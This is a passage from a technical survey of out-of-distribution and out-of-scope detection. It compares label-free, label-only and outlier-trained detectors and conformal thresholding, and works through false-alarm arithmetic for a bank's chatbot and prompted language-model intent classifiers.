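For their main experiment, Du and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with and without its labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the network's features to separate in-distribution images from outliers. With CIFAR-10 images as the outliers, labels raised the AUROC from 85.9% to 89.0%. With images of house numbers as the outliers, the AUROC was already 99.96% without labels, which left almost no room for improvement.

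Both versions are outlier-trained detectors, because the probe was trained on three quarters of each outlier set and tested on the remaining quarter. Like the oracle of Li and colleagues, the probe measures what information the features contain, but it doesn't show how well someone could build a detector without outliers.

Du and colleagues also trained the probe on 300,000 random images instead of the test outliers. Labels then improved the AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 12.3 points, about twice the 6.1-point gain they report for far outliers. But the AUROC only reached 67.7%, and the detector still accepted 91% of the CIFAR-10 images.

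An additional experiment is closer to the bank's situation. It drops the probe and scores each image by its distance to the nearest ID neighbours, which requires no outliers. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the ID data.

| Outliers | Features trained without labels | Features trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 93.9% | 86.3% |
| Textures | 61.7% | 81.1% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 70.7% | 85.3% |
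| Scenes (LSUN, resized) | 57.9% | 85.9% |
| Scenes (LSUN, cropped) | 75.5% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (near) | 58.6% | 74.3% |

Labels improved detection on five of the six outlier sets, but the results fit the theory only loosely. AUROC rose by 15.7 points on the near outliers and by an average of 12.4 on the far sets. Two of the far sets gained more than the near one, and AUROC on house numbers fell. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, labels helped on all six sets, and AUROC on the near outliers, this time from CIFAR-100, rose from 82.0% to 90.9%. Labels therefore help more broadly than the theorem suggests, though they can lower AUROC on some outlier sets.

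### When the training task ignores the classes

In the worst case, unlabelled features contain no information about the classes, contrary to the assumption that they already reveal them. Yang and colleagues, who introduced the adjacent OOD test, proved that detection of new classes must then fail, a problem they call label blindness.

Imagine a set of face photographs in which a person's identity is independent of their expression. A network learns, without labels, to recognise when two crops come from the same photograph, and suppose it can do this perfectly from hair and the shape of the face. The proof treats training as a trade-off between keeping features small and making them useful:

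$$\mathcal{L}=I(x;z)-\beta\,I(z;y_s)$$

Here $z$ stands for the features, $y_s$ for the training task, and $\beta$ for the task's importance. The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Suppose there are four equally common people and two equally common expressions, and the task depends only on who the person is. Identity takes two bits to store and expression takes one. With $\beta$ set to 2, features that store only identity have a loss of 2 − 4 = −2. Features that also store expression have a loss of 3 − 4 = −1, because the extra bit adds to their size without helping with the task. The features with the lowest loss therefore contain no information about expression.

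Choosing training images by expression, for instance including only happy and sad faces, does not fix this if expression is independent of identity. The mix of people stays the same, so the task is unchanged and the same features are useful for it. The features of an angry face follow exactly the same distribution as those of a happy or sad one. Any score computed from them has an AUROC of 50%, and even a probe trained on angry faces could do no better.

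Real data are rarely so neat, so Yang and colleagues extend the argument with Fano's inequality, which limits how accurate a guess can be when the evidence is weak. For the two-way question of whether an input is ID or OOD, it becomes

$$-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)\ \ge\ H(y)-I(z;y)$$

where $e$ is the error rate, $y$ is the correct answer and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about it before seeing the features. If half of all inputs are outliers, $H(y)$ is one bit. Features that provide a tenth of a bit leave 0.9, and the detector must then get at least 32% of its answers wrong.

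### New expressions on familiar faces

Yang and colleagues looked for label blindness in practice by holding out a random quarter of the classes in each of three datasets and using them as outliers. They repeated the test with three different splits. The datasets contain faces with seven expressions, cars sorted by make, model and year into 196 classes, and 101 kinds of food.

One study compared the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of a classifier trained with labels against several label-free methods. SimCLR trains a network to match two altered copies of the same photograph, and rotation training teaches a network to predict how an image has been rotated. Both use distances between features as the OOD score. A diffusion method masks parts of an image in a checkerboard pattern, fills them in, and measures how much the result differs from the original.

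They also tested CLIPN, a zero-shot detector built on CLIP and trained to detect when a class name does not fit an image. Each cell shows AUROC, then FPR95.

| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with labels, MSP | 70.8%, 88.2% | 69.2%, 88.8% | 78.8%, 81.1% |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 52.0%, 95.0% | 52.5%, 94.0% | 61.1%, 91.6% |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0%, 95.1% | 52.7%, 93.7% | 64.4%, 89.3% |
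| Rotation, nearest neighbours | 46.1%, 95.8% | 51.1%, 94.8% | 49.7%, 94.9% |
| Diffusion, perceptual distance | 54.7%, 94.2% | 53.8%, 93.9% | 52.9%, 94.4% |
| CLIPN, "agree to differ" score | 44.2%, 97.5% | 81.1%, 56.6% | 84.9%, 53.9% |
| CLIPN, MSP | 58.7%, 95.9% | 76.5%, 75.4% | 80.5%, 74.0% |

On faces, the label-free methods scored between 46% and 55%, close to guessing. This would not have shown up on ordinary benchmarks. When Yang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images as the outliers for the same face data, SimCLR with nearest neighbours reached an AUROC of 99.7%. Its features were good for telling faces from other pictures but almost useless for recognising a new expression.

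Class labels improved detection, but not enough to make it reliable. The classifier trained with them still accepted 88% of the unseen expressions, compared with 95% for random guessing. This is consistent with the earlier argument that features that separate the known classes may not reveal a new one.

CLIPN beat the labelled classifier on cars and food but did badly on faces. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its pretraining captions, many of which name particular car models or dishes beside pictures much like those in the test. Captions with the word "angry", however, often accompany something other than a face, such as a clenched fist. On cars and food, pretraining had therefore supplied something close to class labels, possibly for held-out classes as well as known ones. This makes CLIPN useful when captions are likely to name the classes in question, but it does not contradict the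 theorem, which concerns training without labels. The choice of score also matters, since "agree to differ" was the best of CLIPN's three scores on cars and food and the worst on faces.

### How far label blindness reaches

The theorem is sound given its premises, but each of them is open to question in a real system.

Independence is the easiest assumption to doubt, because matching two crops of a photograph requires some information about what it shows, and for many datasets that includes the class. Yang and colleagues repeated their test on CIFAR-10, whose classes include aeroplanes and dogs. SimCLR with nearest neighbours got an AUROC of 77.6% on the held-out classes, compared with 85.3% for the classifier trained with labels. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 68.8% and 78.3%. Labels improved detection on both datasets, but features trained without them still scored well above the 50% expected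 by chance.

An AUROC near 50% also doesn't prove that the features lack the information, because the score may not use it. In experiments by Du and colleagues on CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours on features trained without labels gave an AUROC of 58.6%, while the probe trained on outliers got 85.9%. A more direct test for the faces would be to train a small classifier to recognise the expressions from the frozen SimCLR features and measure its accuracy.

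The proof also requires features that contain no more information than the task needs. Yang and colleagues rely on earlier work which argues that deep networks compress their inputs in this way. However, a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, enough to hold details its task does not need. If some information about the expression remains, a detector can use it, although Fano's inequality still limits how much a small amount can help.

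It is still unclear whether adjacent outliers will turn up in practice. Yang and colleagues prove that a finite random sample always leaves some chance that the next input belongs to a class missing from it, but their proof does not give the size of that chance. If a class makes up one message in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 messages will miss it 37% of the time, while a sample of 10,000 will miss it about once in 22,000 times.

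Their better argument is that nobody can collect future data in advance. A set of medical images collected today, however large, contains no examples of diseases that first appear next year. Likewise, a bank that starts offering travel insurance will get new questions about it that look much like its other messages.

Yang and colleagues give two examples where this problem does not arise. A classifier of Second World War aircraft will never meet a new class, and a system meant to detect any disease can safely treat a new disease as a known one. A builder who expects only far outliers can also skip labelling, at least for detection.

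### Style and content in text

Experiments on text had already suggested a similar division. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) used English datasets to compare a label-only detector, the MSP of a RoBERTa classifier, with a label-free one, the perplexity of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on ID text.

We can split the features of a text into semantic ones, which depend on its class, and background ones, such as style or subject matter, which do not. A classifier's probabilities do not depend on the background, because it is equally likely under every class and cancels out. Suppose there are only two intents, "PIN change" and "interest rate", which are equally common, and the wording of a message has a probability of 0.2 under the first and 0.05 under the second. The classifier gives "PIN change" a probability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05), or 0.8. If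 the message is in slang that is a hundred times rarer than ordinary style under both intents, that probability is still 0.8, but the estimated density of the message falls by a factor of a hundred.

The results mostly followed this reasoning. The table gives AUROC for five of the fourteen pairs of datasets in the main comparison.

| ID data | Outliers | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five news categories | 36 other news categories | 60.2% | 78.9% |
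| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other Wikipedia categories | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Short film reviews, by sentiment | Business reviews, by sentiment | 98.7% | 57.5% |
| Sentence pairs from image captions (SNLI) | Sentence pairs from another source (RTE) | 94.6% | 78.7% |
| Sentence pairs from many genres (MNLI) | RTE | 68.0% | 76.5% |

MSP won on both pairs with new classes. Perplexity won on eleven of the twelve pairs with covariate shift, where the source changed but the task stayed much the same; the exception is the last row.

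The usefulness of those eleven wins depends on the classifier. The one trained on short film reviews was 94.4% accurate on business reviews, slightly better than on its own test data, so flagging those reviews would only have produced false alarms. But the accuracy of the classifier trained on SNLI fell from 90.1% to 67.5% on RTE, so flagging RTE examples would have been useful.

Someone could also evade a perplexity-based detector by repeating a phrase. Arora and colleagues tested sentence pairs altered to include "and true is true" five times. Language models assign high probability to repeated text, so the altered pairs looked more normal than the originals, and perplexity's AUROC was 19.6%. MSP's AUROC was 51.6%, little better than guessing.

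This comparison cannot isolate the effect of labels, since the two detectors also use different models and different kinds of score. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, came closer by measuring distances in RoBERTa's features before and after fine-tuning on labelled ID data. The table gives AUROC for the pre-trained model and for the versions fine-tuned with ordinary cross-entropy.

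| ID data | Outliers | Nearest neighbours, untuned | Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis, untuned | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 100% | 92.2% | 100% | 94.5% |
| Long film reviews | Short film reviews | 96.7% | 86.5% | 99.6% | 89.3% |
| Some news categories | Other news categories | 81.6% | 92.5% | 55.0% | 87.7% |

Without fine-tuning, the model places texts from one source in a tight cluster, far from texts from other sources. Fine-tuning splits this cluster into one group per class, and outliers from other sources can end up between the groups. When the outliers come from the same source as the in-distribution data, the two clusters overlap before fine-tuning, and separating the known classes makes new classes easier to distinguish.

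Some of the perfect scores are probably due to easy tests, since newsgroup posts and sentence pairs differ in length and layout as well as subject. But the untuned model did nearly as well when the outliers were long film reviews, with an FPR95 below 2%.

On news, the untuned Mahalanobis detector used class labels but did much worse than nearest neighbours, which used none. Using labels only in the score did not make up for features in which the categories overlap, so labels appear to help mainly by reshaping the features during training. This single comparison is not conclusive, because the Mahalanobis formula may also have suited those features badly.

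Lang and colleagues list this work among methods that use ID labels, but the untuned nearest-neighbour detector is label-free. It scored 81.6% on new categories of news, another sign that label blindness is a matter of degree. The underlying model was trained to predict missing words, which depend to some extent on what a text is about. Shaheen and Mendelson's label-free detector also did well on held-out news topics, but did worse on the narrowly defined intents of CLINC150.

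A bank's intents resemble those in CLINC150 more than they resemble news topics. The words "bill", "water" and "due" show that a message is about paying for water, but without labelled examples, a model may not emphasise the finer distinction between a customer who wants a balance and one who wants a date.

Fine-tuning can still make detection worse. In one of the newsgroup tests by Uppaal and colleagues, the AUROC with Mahalanobis distance fell from 95.5% after one pass through the training data to 91.9% after ten. They suggest stopping early, once the classifier is accurate enough. A bank could also keep an untuned copy of the model to catch messages from unrelated subjects, and use the fine-tuned classifier to catch out-of-distribution messages that resemble its normal ones. But if each detector wrongly flags 5% of normal messages, the two together could wrongly flag up to 10%.

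## Comparing the classes fairly and setting the alarm threshold

If an outlier-trained detector beats a label-only one on a benchmark, it may have learned something useful from the outliers, or the benchmark may have been biased in its favour. A bank choosing between the two detectors needs to know which explanation is right. It must then decide how high a score should raise an alarm.

### Test outliers in the training data

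Training on the test outliers is the most direct way to make a comparison unfair. If requests to freeze an account appear in both the bank's file of failed messages and the test, a detector trained on that file has an advantage over one trained only on labelled messages, because its training data included the same kind of outlier.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in the first version of OpenOOD, some training outliers belonged to the same categories as the test outliers. In version 1.5, they used separate outlier categories for training, tuning and testing. For example, to build the auxiliary set TIN-597, they started with the 800 ImageNet categories absent from Tiny ImageNet, one of the test sets, and removed 203 related to the CIFAR classes.

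The table gives AUROC for near outliers, then for far ones. All the networks are ResNet-18s.

| ID data | MSP | Nearest neighbours | Outlier exposure (OE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0%, 90.7% | 90.6%, 93.0% | 94.8%, 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3%, 77.8% | 80.2%, 82.4% | 88.3%, 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3%, 90.1% | 81.6%, 93.2% | 84.8%, 89.0% |

OE did better than both label-only scores on near outliers, but on ImageNet-200 it was the worst of the three on far outliers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that outliers help mainly when the test outliers resemble them. TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet share no categories, but both consist of ImageNet photographs, and Tiny ImageNet makes up half of the near-outlier test for the two CIFAR datasets. Keeping the categories separate therefore prevents the most serious leakage, but it doesn't make the test outliers unfamiliar.

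Training on outliers does not guarantee a good result either. On CIFAR-100, MCD, which trains on outliers, scored 77.1% on near outliers and 74.7% on far ones, below plain MSP on both.

Zhang and colleagues report no results for outlier-trained detectors on the full thousand-class ImageNet, the largest scale in the benchmark, because they found it hard to collect training images that do not overlap the test outliers. The benchmark therefore cannot compare the classes of detector at that scale.

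### Test outliers in the settings

Outliers can also help a label-only detector when they are used to tune its settings, as they were for ODIN. OpenOOD v1.5 tunes detectors on separate validation outliers, but for CIFAR these are twenty held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet, which also supplies one of the near-OOD test sets.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that the choice of tuning data could change the ranking of detectors, and they proposed a way to tune with in-distribution data alone. Their method holds out some of the known classes, trains a new classifier on the rest, and treats the held-out classes as outliers. It repeats this with different held-out classes, picks the settings that work best on average, and applies them to the original classifier.

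They compared this with tuning on random noise and on in-distribution (ID) images with tiny changes designed to confuse the classifier. The table gives average AUROC on near outliers with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The detectors VRA and PLF rescale a network's internal features before computing a score.

| Detector | Number of settings | Noise | Altered ID images | Held-out ID classes | Real outliers |
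|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.5% | 90.6% |
| VRA | 3 | 72.2% | 86.8% | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| PLF | 7 | 83.7% | 85.9% | 86.8% | 89.7% |

The nearest-neighbour score barely changed, while the scores of detectors with more settings depended heavily on the tuning data. MSP, which has nothing to tune, scored 88.0% on the same benchmark. VRA and PLF beat it when tuned on real outliers but fell behind it when tuned on ID data alone. The margins are small, but a bank with no outliers could reasonably choose MSP over VRA and PLF, even though both rank above it in the published results.

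Holding out classes requires class labels and many rounds of training. The builder of a label-free detector has no classes to hold out.

### Differences in style

Test outliers usually come from a different dataset, so a detector can score well by recognising a camera, an image size or a writing style. Zhang and colleagues excluded two popular test sets of resized images because resizing had left visible artefacts that made the images trivially easy to detect.

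They also tested for this problem by adding blurred photographs, drawings and newly collected photographs of the known classes to the ID test data for ImageNet. A detector of semantic shift should accept these images. With them included, however, the AUROC of MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near outliers and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far ones, and most other detectors lost more than ten points on near outliers. Tests with adjacent outliers avoid this problem.

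### Outlier exposure at a larger scale

An average over several test sets can also mislead if most of them are easy. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on six other datasets, including house numbers, textures and scenes. They also ran tests with held-out classes. For OE they used either 300,000 random images or YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million web photographs. The table gives AUROC with MSP as the score.

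| Test outliers | No outliers in training | OE, random images | OE, YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six other datasets, average | 93.4% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Held-out CIFAR-10 classes | 91.8% | 96.3% | 90.2% |
| Fifty CIFAR-100 classes | 90.2% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| Held-out Tiny ImageNet classes | 79.8% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

With the random images, OE appears to nearly solve the problem in every row except the last. With YFCC15M, it kept most of its advantage on the six other datasets but did worse than ordinary training on two of the three tests with new classes.

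Wang and colleagues then tested larger images with a ResNet-50. The test outliers were new ImageNet classes and new kinds of bird, car and aircraft. They divided each set into easy and hard classes by similarity to the known classes. The auxiliary outliers came from Places, a collection of scene photographs, or from YFCC15M. The table gives AUROC with the maximum logit, first for easy classes and then for hard ones.

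| New classes | No outliers in training | OE, Places | OE, YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.3%, 75.1% | 82.4%, 75.6% | 79.4%, 72.6% |
| Birds | 88.3%, 79.3% | 79.2%, 73.8% | 75.2%, 70.3% |
| Cars | 94.0%, 82.2% | 91.0%, 78.7% | 84.0%, 71.3% |
| Aircraft | 90.7%, 82.6% | 88.4%, 79.2% | 74.2%, 66.6% |

Scene photographs helped slightly with new ImageNet classes but hurt in every other test. YFCC15M hurt in every test, even though it is huge and varied.

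Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to a poor match between the auxiliary and test outliers. They measured the distance between the two sets in a network's features and found that OE did worse as the distance grew, on both small and large datasets. Scale may matter mostly because a suitable auxiliary set is harder to find for a large and varied problem. The small CIFAR-10 tests support this, because OE also lost its advantage on new classes there when the auxiliary set changed. To measure this distance, a builder needs a sample of the outliers that the system will meet.

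Their overall averages also include tests in which a detector is supposed to flag corrupted photographs or drawings of known classes. OE scored lower on those tests, but that doesn't matter to someone who wants to catch only new classes. Its lower scores on new birds, cars and aircraft are stronger evidence against it.

### Apple leaves, cars and flowers

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) compared methods that assume different kinds of data on a practical problem. The ID data were 15,675 photographs of apple leaves, either healthy or with one of four diseases. Every method started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. For training outliers, Shah used 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a set of photographs that ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel. The test outliers were images of cars, textures and flowers.

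| Method | Training outliers | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Energy | None | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | None | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| WOODS | 1,600, mixed with unlabelled leaves | 77.7% | 87.4% | 76.2% |
| OE | 1,600 | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy with fine-tuning | 1,600 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
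| Extra class for outliers | 1,600 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

The figures are AUROC values. MSP could not distinguish cars from apple leaves, which fits the earlier argument that a classifier trained in a single setting may never learn what that setting looks like. Replacing the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class improved detection considerably without any outliers, because all five outputs can be low at once.

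The extra-class model, OE and energy fine-tuning all trained on the same 1,600 images, marked as outliers. Shah nevertheless treats the extra class as an upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking because it needs labelled outliers. Since the three detectors used the same data, the difference in their scores must come from how they learned. The extra-class model started from the ImageNet weights and used yes-or-no outputs, while OE made small adjustments to a finished softmax classifier. The designs performed about equally well when Bitterwolf and colleagues gave them the same training schedule.

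The choice of score also explains part of the gap between the classes. Shah used the ordinary classifier's features to measure the distance from each flower to its nearest neighbours among the training leaves. This score needs no outliers for training, yet its AUROC was 81%, almost as high as OE's.

The near-perfect scores also reflect an easy test. None of the images in the training outliers or the three test sets show apple leaves, so the model only needs to learn what an apple leaf looks like to use the extra class correctly. Shah counts flowers as near outliers, but a grower would probably worry more about a leaf with a sixth disease, which none of the tests included.

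### Setting the false-alarm rate with in-distribution data

After choosing a detector, the bank needs a threshold. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, can set one from ID messages alone. The bank puts aside $n$ normal messages that it did not use in training, called the calibration set, and computes their OOD scores. It then ranks each new message $x$ among them:

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration scores at least as high as }S(x)}{n+1}$$

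The bank flags the message if $p(x)$ is at most $\alpha$, the false-alarm rate the bank has chosen. Suppose there are 99 calibration messages and $\alpha$ is 5%. A new message that scores higher than all but three of them has a $p(x)$ of 4/100, so the bank flags it. If it scores higher than all but ten, $p(x)$ is 11/100 and the message passes.

If the new message is also normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of landing in the top five, and ties can only make a false alarm less likely. This limit on false alarms holds for any detector, however bad, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch outliers. A detector that gave every message a random score would flag 5% of normal messages and 5% of outliers.

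It holds only if the calibration messages and future normal messages are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of any sequence of scores. New slang breaks this condition, and so does a change in the law that prompts thousands of customers to ask about interest rates in an unfamiliar way. Reusing training messages for calibration also breaks it, because a detector tends to give them unusually low scores. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the method tests for exchangeability with the calibration data. An alarm is therefore evidence that a message differs from that data in some way, but not necessarily in its intent.

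The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the bank might have collected. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that it may not hold for the particular set the bank has. With 99 calibration messages, the detector's long-run false-alarm rate has a 44% chance of being above 5%.

*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a way to choose a stricter cutoff that keeps the false-alarm rate below a target with a stated probability. To be 90% sure of staying below 5%, a bank with 99 calibration messages would have to flag only messages with a $p(x)$ of 0.02 or less. With 999 calibration messages, it could use a cutoff of 0.041 and catch more outliers. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate that holds for every threshold at once, so an operator can adjust the threshold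 later without losing the guarantee.

No comparable method can limit missed outliers using ID data alone, because the calibration set contains no information about how outliers score. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses conformal thresholds to reject unsupported requests to language-model services, also needs real outliers to measure how many it misses.

### A day of alarms

Suppose the bank's chatbot receives 10,000 messages a day and 2% are outliers. The threshold keeps 95% of ID messages, and the detector's FPR95 is 40%.

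| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal messages | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Outliers | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 610 | 9,390 | 10,000 |

Only 120 of the 610 alarms are right, or about one in five. The detector catches most of the outliers, but normal messages are so common that 5% of them outnumber all the outliers put together. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of outliers, $\alpha$ the false-alarm rate and $m$ the share of outliers missed, the share of alarms that are right is

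$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)\alpha}$$

The next table keeps the same detector and threshold and changes only the share of outliers.

| Share of outliers | False alarms | Outliers caught | Outliers missed | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 499 | 12 | 8 | 2% |
| 2% | 490 | 120 | 80 | 20% |
| 10% | 450 | 600 | 400 | 57% |
| 30% | 350 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 84% |

AUROC and FPR95 would be identical in all four rows. Benchmarks can make the alarms look more useful than they would be in practice, because outliers are so common in them. One near-outlier set in OpenOOD v1.5 has 49,000 images, compared with 45,000 ID test images for the full ImageNet.

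A better detector would not solve this problem at the same threshold. Even if it caught all 200 outliers, it would still raise 490 false alarms, and only 29% of its alarms would be right. A stricter threshold might help more. If it kept 99% of normal messages and caught 70 outliers, it would raise 98 false alarms and 42% of the alarms would be right, but it would miss 130 outliers instead of 80.

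Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm false alarms and missed outliers do. At the original threshold, the bank gets about four false alarms for each outlier it catches. A missed outlier can send a payment to the wrong place, so that ratio may be acceptable if an alarm only transfers the customer to a member of staff, but probably not if each alarm freezes an account.

### What the operator can estimate before launch

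Any bank with spare ID messages can predict the 490 false alarms if normal traffic stays the same and it knows roughly how many messages to expect. Predicting the other numbers in the example requires information about outliers, and the three data classes differ in how much they provide.

With a label-free detector, the bank can predict the false alarms but little else. It could test the detector on damaged or invented messages, but the result would depend on how the bank made them.

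Class labels allow a better test. The bank can remove one intent, retrain the classifier on the other nine, and count how many messages with the missing intent the new detector accepts. Repeating this for each intent gives a range of miss rates for new requests that resemble existing ones. The range is a poor guide to miss rates for spam or questions about Peru, and it may not cover a request that is closer to a known intent than the known intents are to each other. With labels, the bank can also count how many false alarms would stop a message that the classifier was about to send to the wrong form.

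With real outliers, the bank can keep some out of training and measure the miss rate on them directly, but the estimate applies only to outliers from the same source. The two-way classifier tested by Bitterwolf and colleagues accepted almost no photographs from its auxiliary collection that had been kept out of training, but it accepted most CIFAR-100 images. If the bank's outlier file contains only messages that an older detector flagged, it leaves out the kind that detector missed, and the new miss rate will look too low.

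A file of outliers does not reveal how common they are, unless it comes from a random sample of traffic that staff have checked. The number of alarms after launch doesn't settle this either. In the example, 6.1% of messages raise an alarm, slightly more than the 5% expected if all traffic were normal. All of these situations would produce the same 610 alarms:

| Outliers in the traffic | Share missed | Outliers caught | False alarms |
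|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | 0% | 116 | 494 |
| 200 | 40% | 120 | 490 |
| 733 | 80% | 147 | 463 |

Staff who check the alarms will find that roughly one in five is correct in the first two cases and one in four in the third, which gives little sign that hundreds of outliers are getting through. To find those outliers, they have to read messages the detector accepted. In the second case, only 80 of the 9,390 accepted messages are outliers, so a random sample of 500 would contain about four.

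## Intent classifiers and assistants limited to one domain

Chatbot researchers call a request out of scope if it fits none of the supported intents, as with the water-bill question. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150 to test how well classifiers detect such requests. The dataset contains 22,500 supported requests, spread over 150 intents in ten domains, and 1,200 out-of-scope ones. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues took their fifteen banking intents from it.

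### Three schemes on one dataset

Larson and colleagues compared several ways of detecting out-of-scope requests with a classifier. One adds an extra class for these requests, and another trains a separate classifier to distinguish them from supported requests. Both learn from real out-of-scope messages, so Lang and colleagues list them among the methods with OOD data. A third puts a threshold on the ordinary classifier's confidence. Training that classifier requires no outliers, but the method still uses them if the builder chooses the threshold with out-of-scope examples. The classifiers tested in 2019 sorted supported requests well but struggled to identify out-of-scope ones.

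In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) retested the extra-class scheme using a version of CLINC150 with 250 out-of-scope training messages. They compared the scheme with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model given only a prompt.

| Detector | Out-of-scope training messages | Supported requests sorted correctly | Out-of-scope requests caught | Median time |
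|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier, extra class | 250 | 90.7% | 36.4% | under 0.1 ms |
| RoBERTa, extra class | 250 | 96.0% | 58.1% | 2.4 ms |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | None | 89.2% | 85.6% | 981 ms |

Rodrigues and Vas conclude that the language model is far better at abstaining. But they also report F1, which combines the share of outliers caught, $R$, with the share of alarms that are right, $P$:

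$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

RoBERTa's F1 of 73.0% implies that about 98% of its alarms were correct, or about 11 false alarms on 4,500 supported requests. Claude's F1 of 85.0% implies about 158 false alarms on the same requests. The two systems therefore balance misses against false alarms very differently, and a lower threshold on RoBERTa's extra class would have caught more outliers. At the same rates, on a day with 10,000 messages including 200 outliers, RoBERTa would raise 116 correct alarms and 24 false ones, and Claude would raise 171 correct and 344 false.

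### Prompting a language model

A prompted detector is a language model instructed to label a message with an intent or as out of scope. The prompts in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describe the task, list the possible intents, define an out-of-scope label, and give the preceding conversation and the required output format. The model then writes one of the labels. The operator has no score to compare with a threshold, and so must rewrite the prompt and test it again to change the false-alarm rate.

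The builder has to supply only the names of the intents, so this method is closest to the label-only class. In Rodrigues and Vas's test, it cost $0.25 per thousand requests, and the slowest 5% of replies took at least 1.8 seconds.

Scores on CLINC150 may overstate these models' ability, since the dataset has been public since 2019 and could be in their training data. Its requests also don't come from a deployed chatbot, as Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) point out in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*. They tested seven language models on six sets of real customer messages, adding intent descriptions and similar training examples to each prompt. The best model caught 64% of out-of-scope messages on average. A small fine-tuned sentence encoder caught 38%, or 49% when its training included messages with deleted or scrambled keywords.

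The paper tested models from 2024, but its experiment on the design of intents may be less dated than its other results. Arora and colleagues merged narrow intents into broader ones and varied how many the prompt listed. Broadening the intents and listing more of them each made out-of-scope detection worse, much more so for the language models than for the small encoder. If a bank replaces "account blocked" and "PIN change" with "account help", the new label seems to cover the out-of-scope request "Please freeze my account". The experiment used at most five labels at a time, so it can't show how far the decline continues.

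Many assistants have no list of intents, only a system prompt describing their purpose. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) set up 21 such assistants and asked each one 50 questions on its own subject and 3,351 exam questions on other subjects.

| Model | Own questions accepted | Exam questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |
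| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |

The largest models of 2025 did well, but Claude 3.5 Haiku answered nearly everything. The test measures whether a model declines to answer, which is not quite the same as detection, so Haiku may well have recognized that the exam questions were off topic and answered them anyway. Exam questions are also far outliers for a bank's assistant, so a high refusal rate on them is poor evidence that a model would refuse requests for banking services the bank doesn't offer.

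*RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public archive. A short call to a language model first screens out off-topic messages. If a message is on topic but the documents retrieved for it don't contain an answer, the main model is instructed to say so and refer the user to the support team.

### Sending only the doubtful messages

Because a language model takes a second per message, some systems use a small classifier for the easy cases. Arora and colleagues called the language model only when repeated runs of their encoder, each with random parts switched off, gave different results. When the training and test messages came from the same source, the combined system's F1 was within about two points of the language model's, and it took roughly half the time.

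*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* describes UDRIL, a system that measures uncertainty by how poorly a message's features can be reconstructed from those of the training messages, and sends uncertain messages to Llama 3.1 8B. In a test on 6,492 messages from a working chatbot, with Llama handling every message, fine-tuning Llama raised the share of out-of-scope messages caught from 40% to 70% and accuracy on supported requests from 77% to 86%. With or without fine-tuning, only about half of the messages flagged as out-of-scope actually were.

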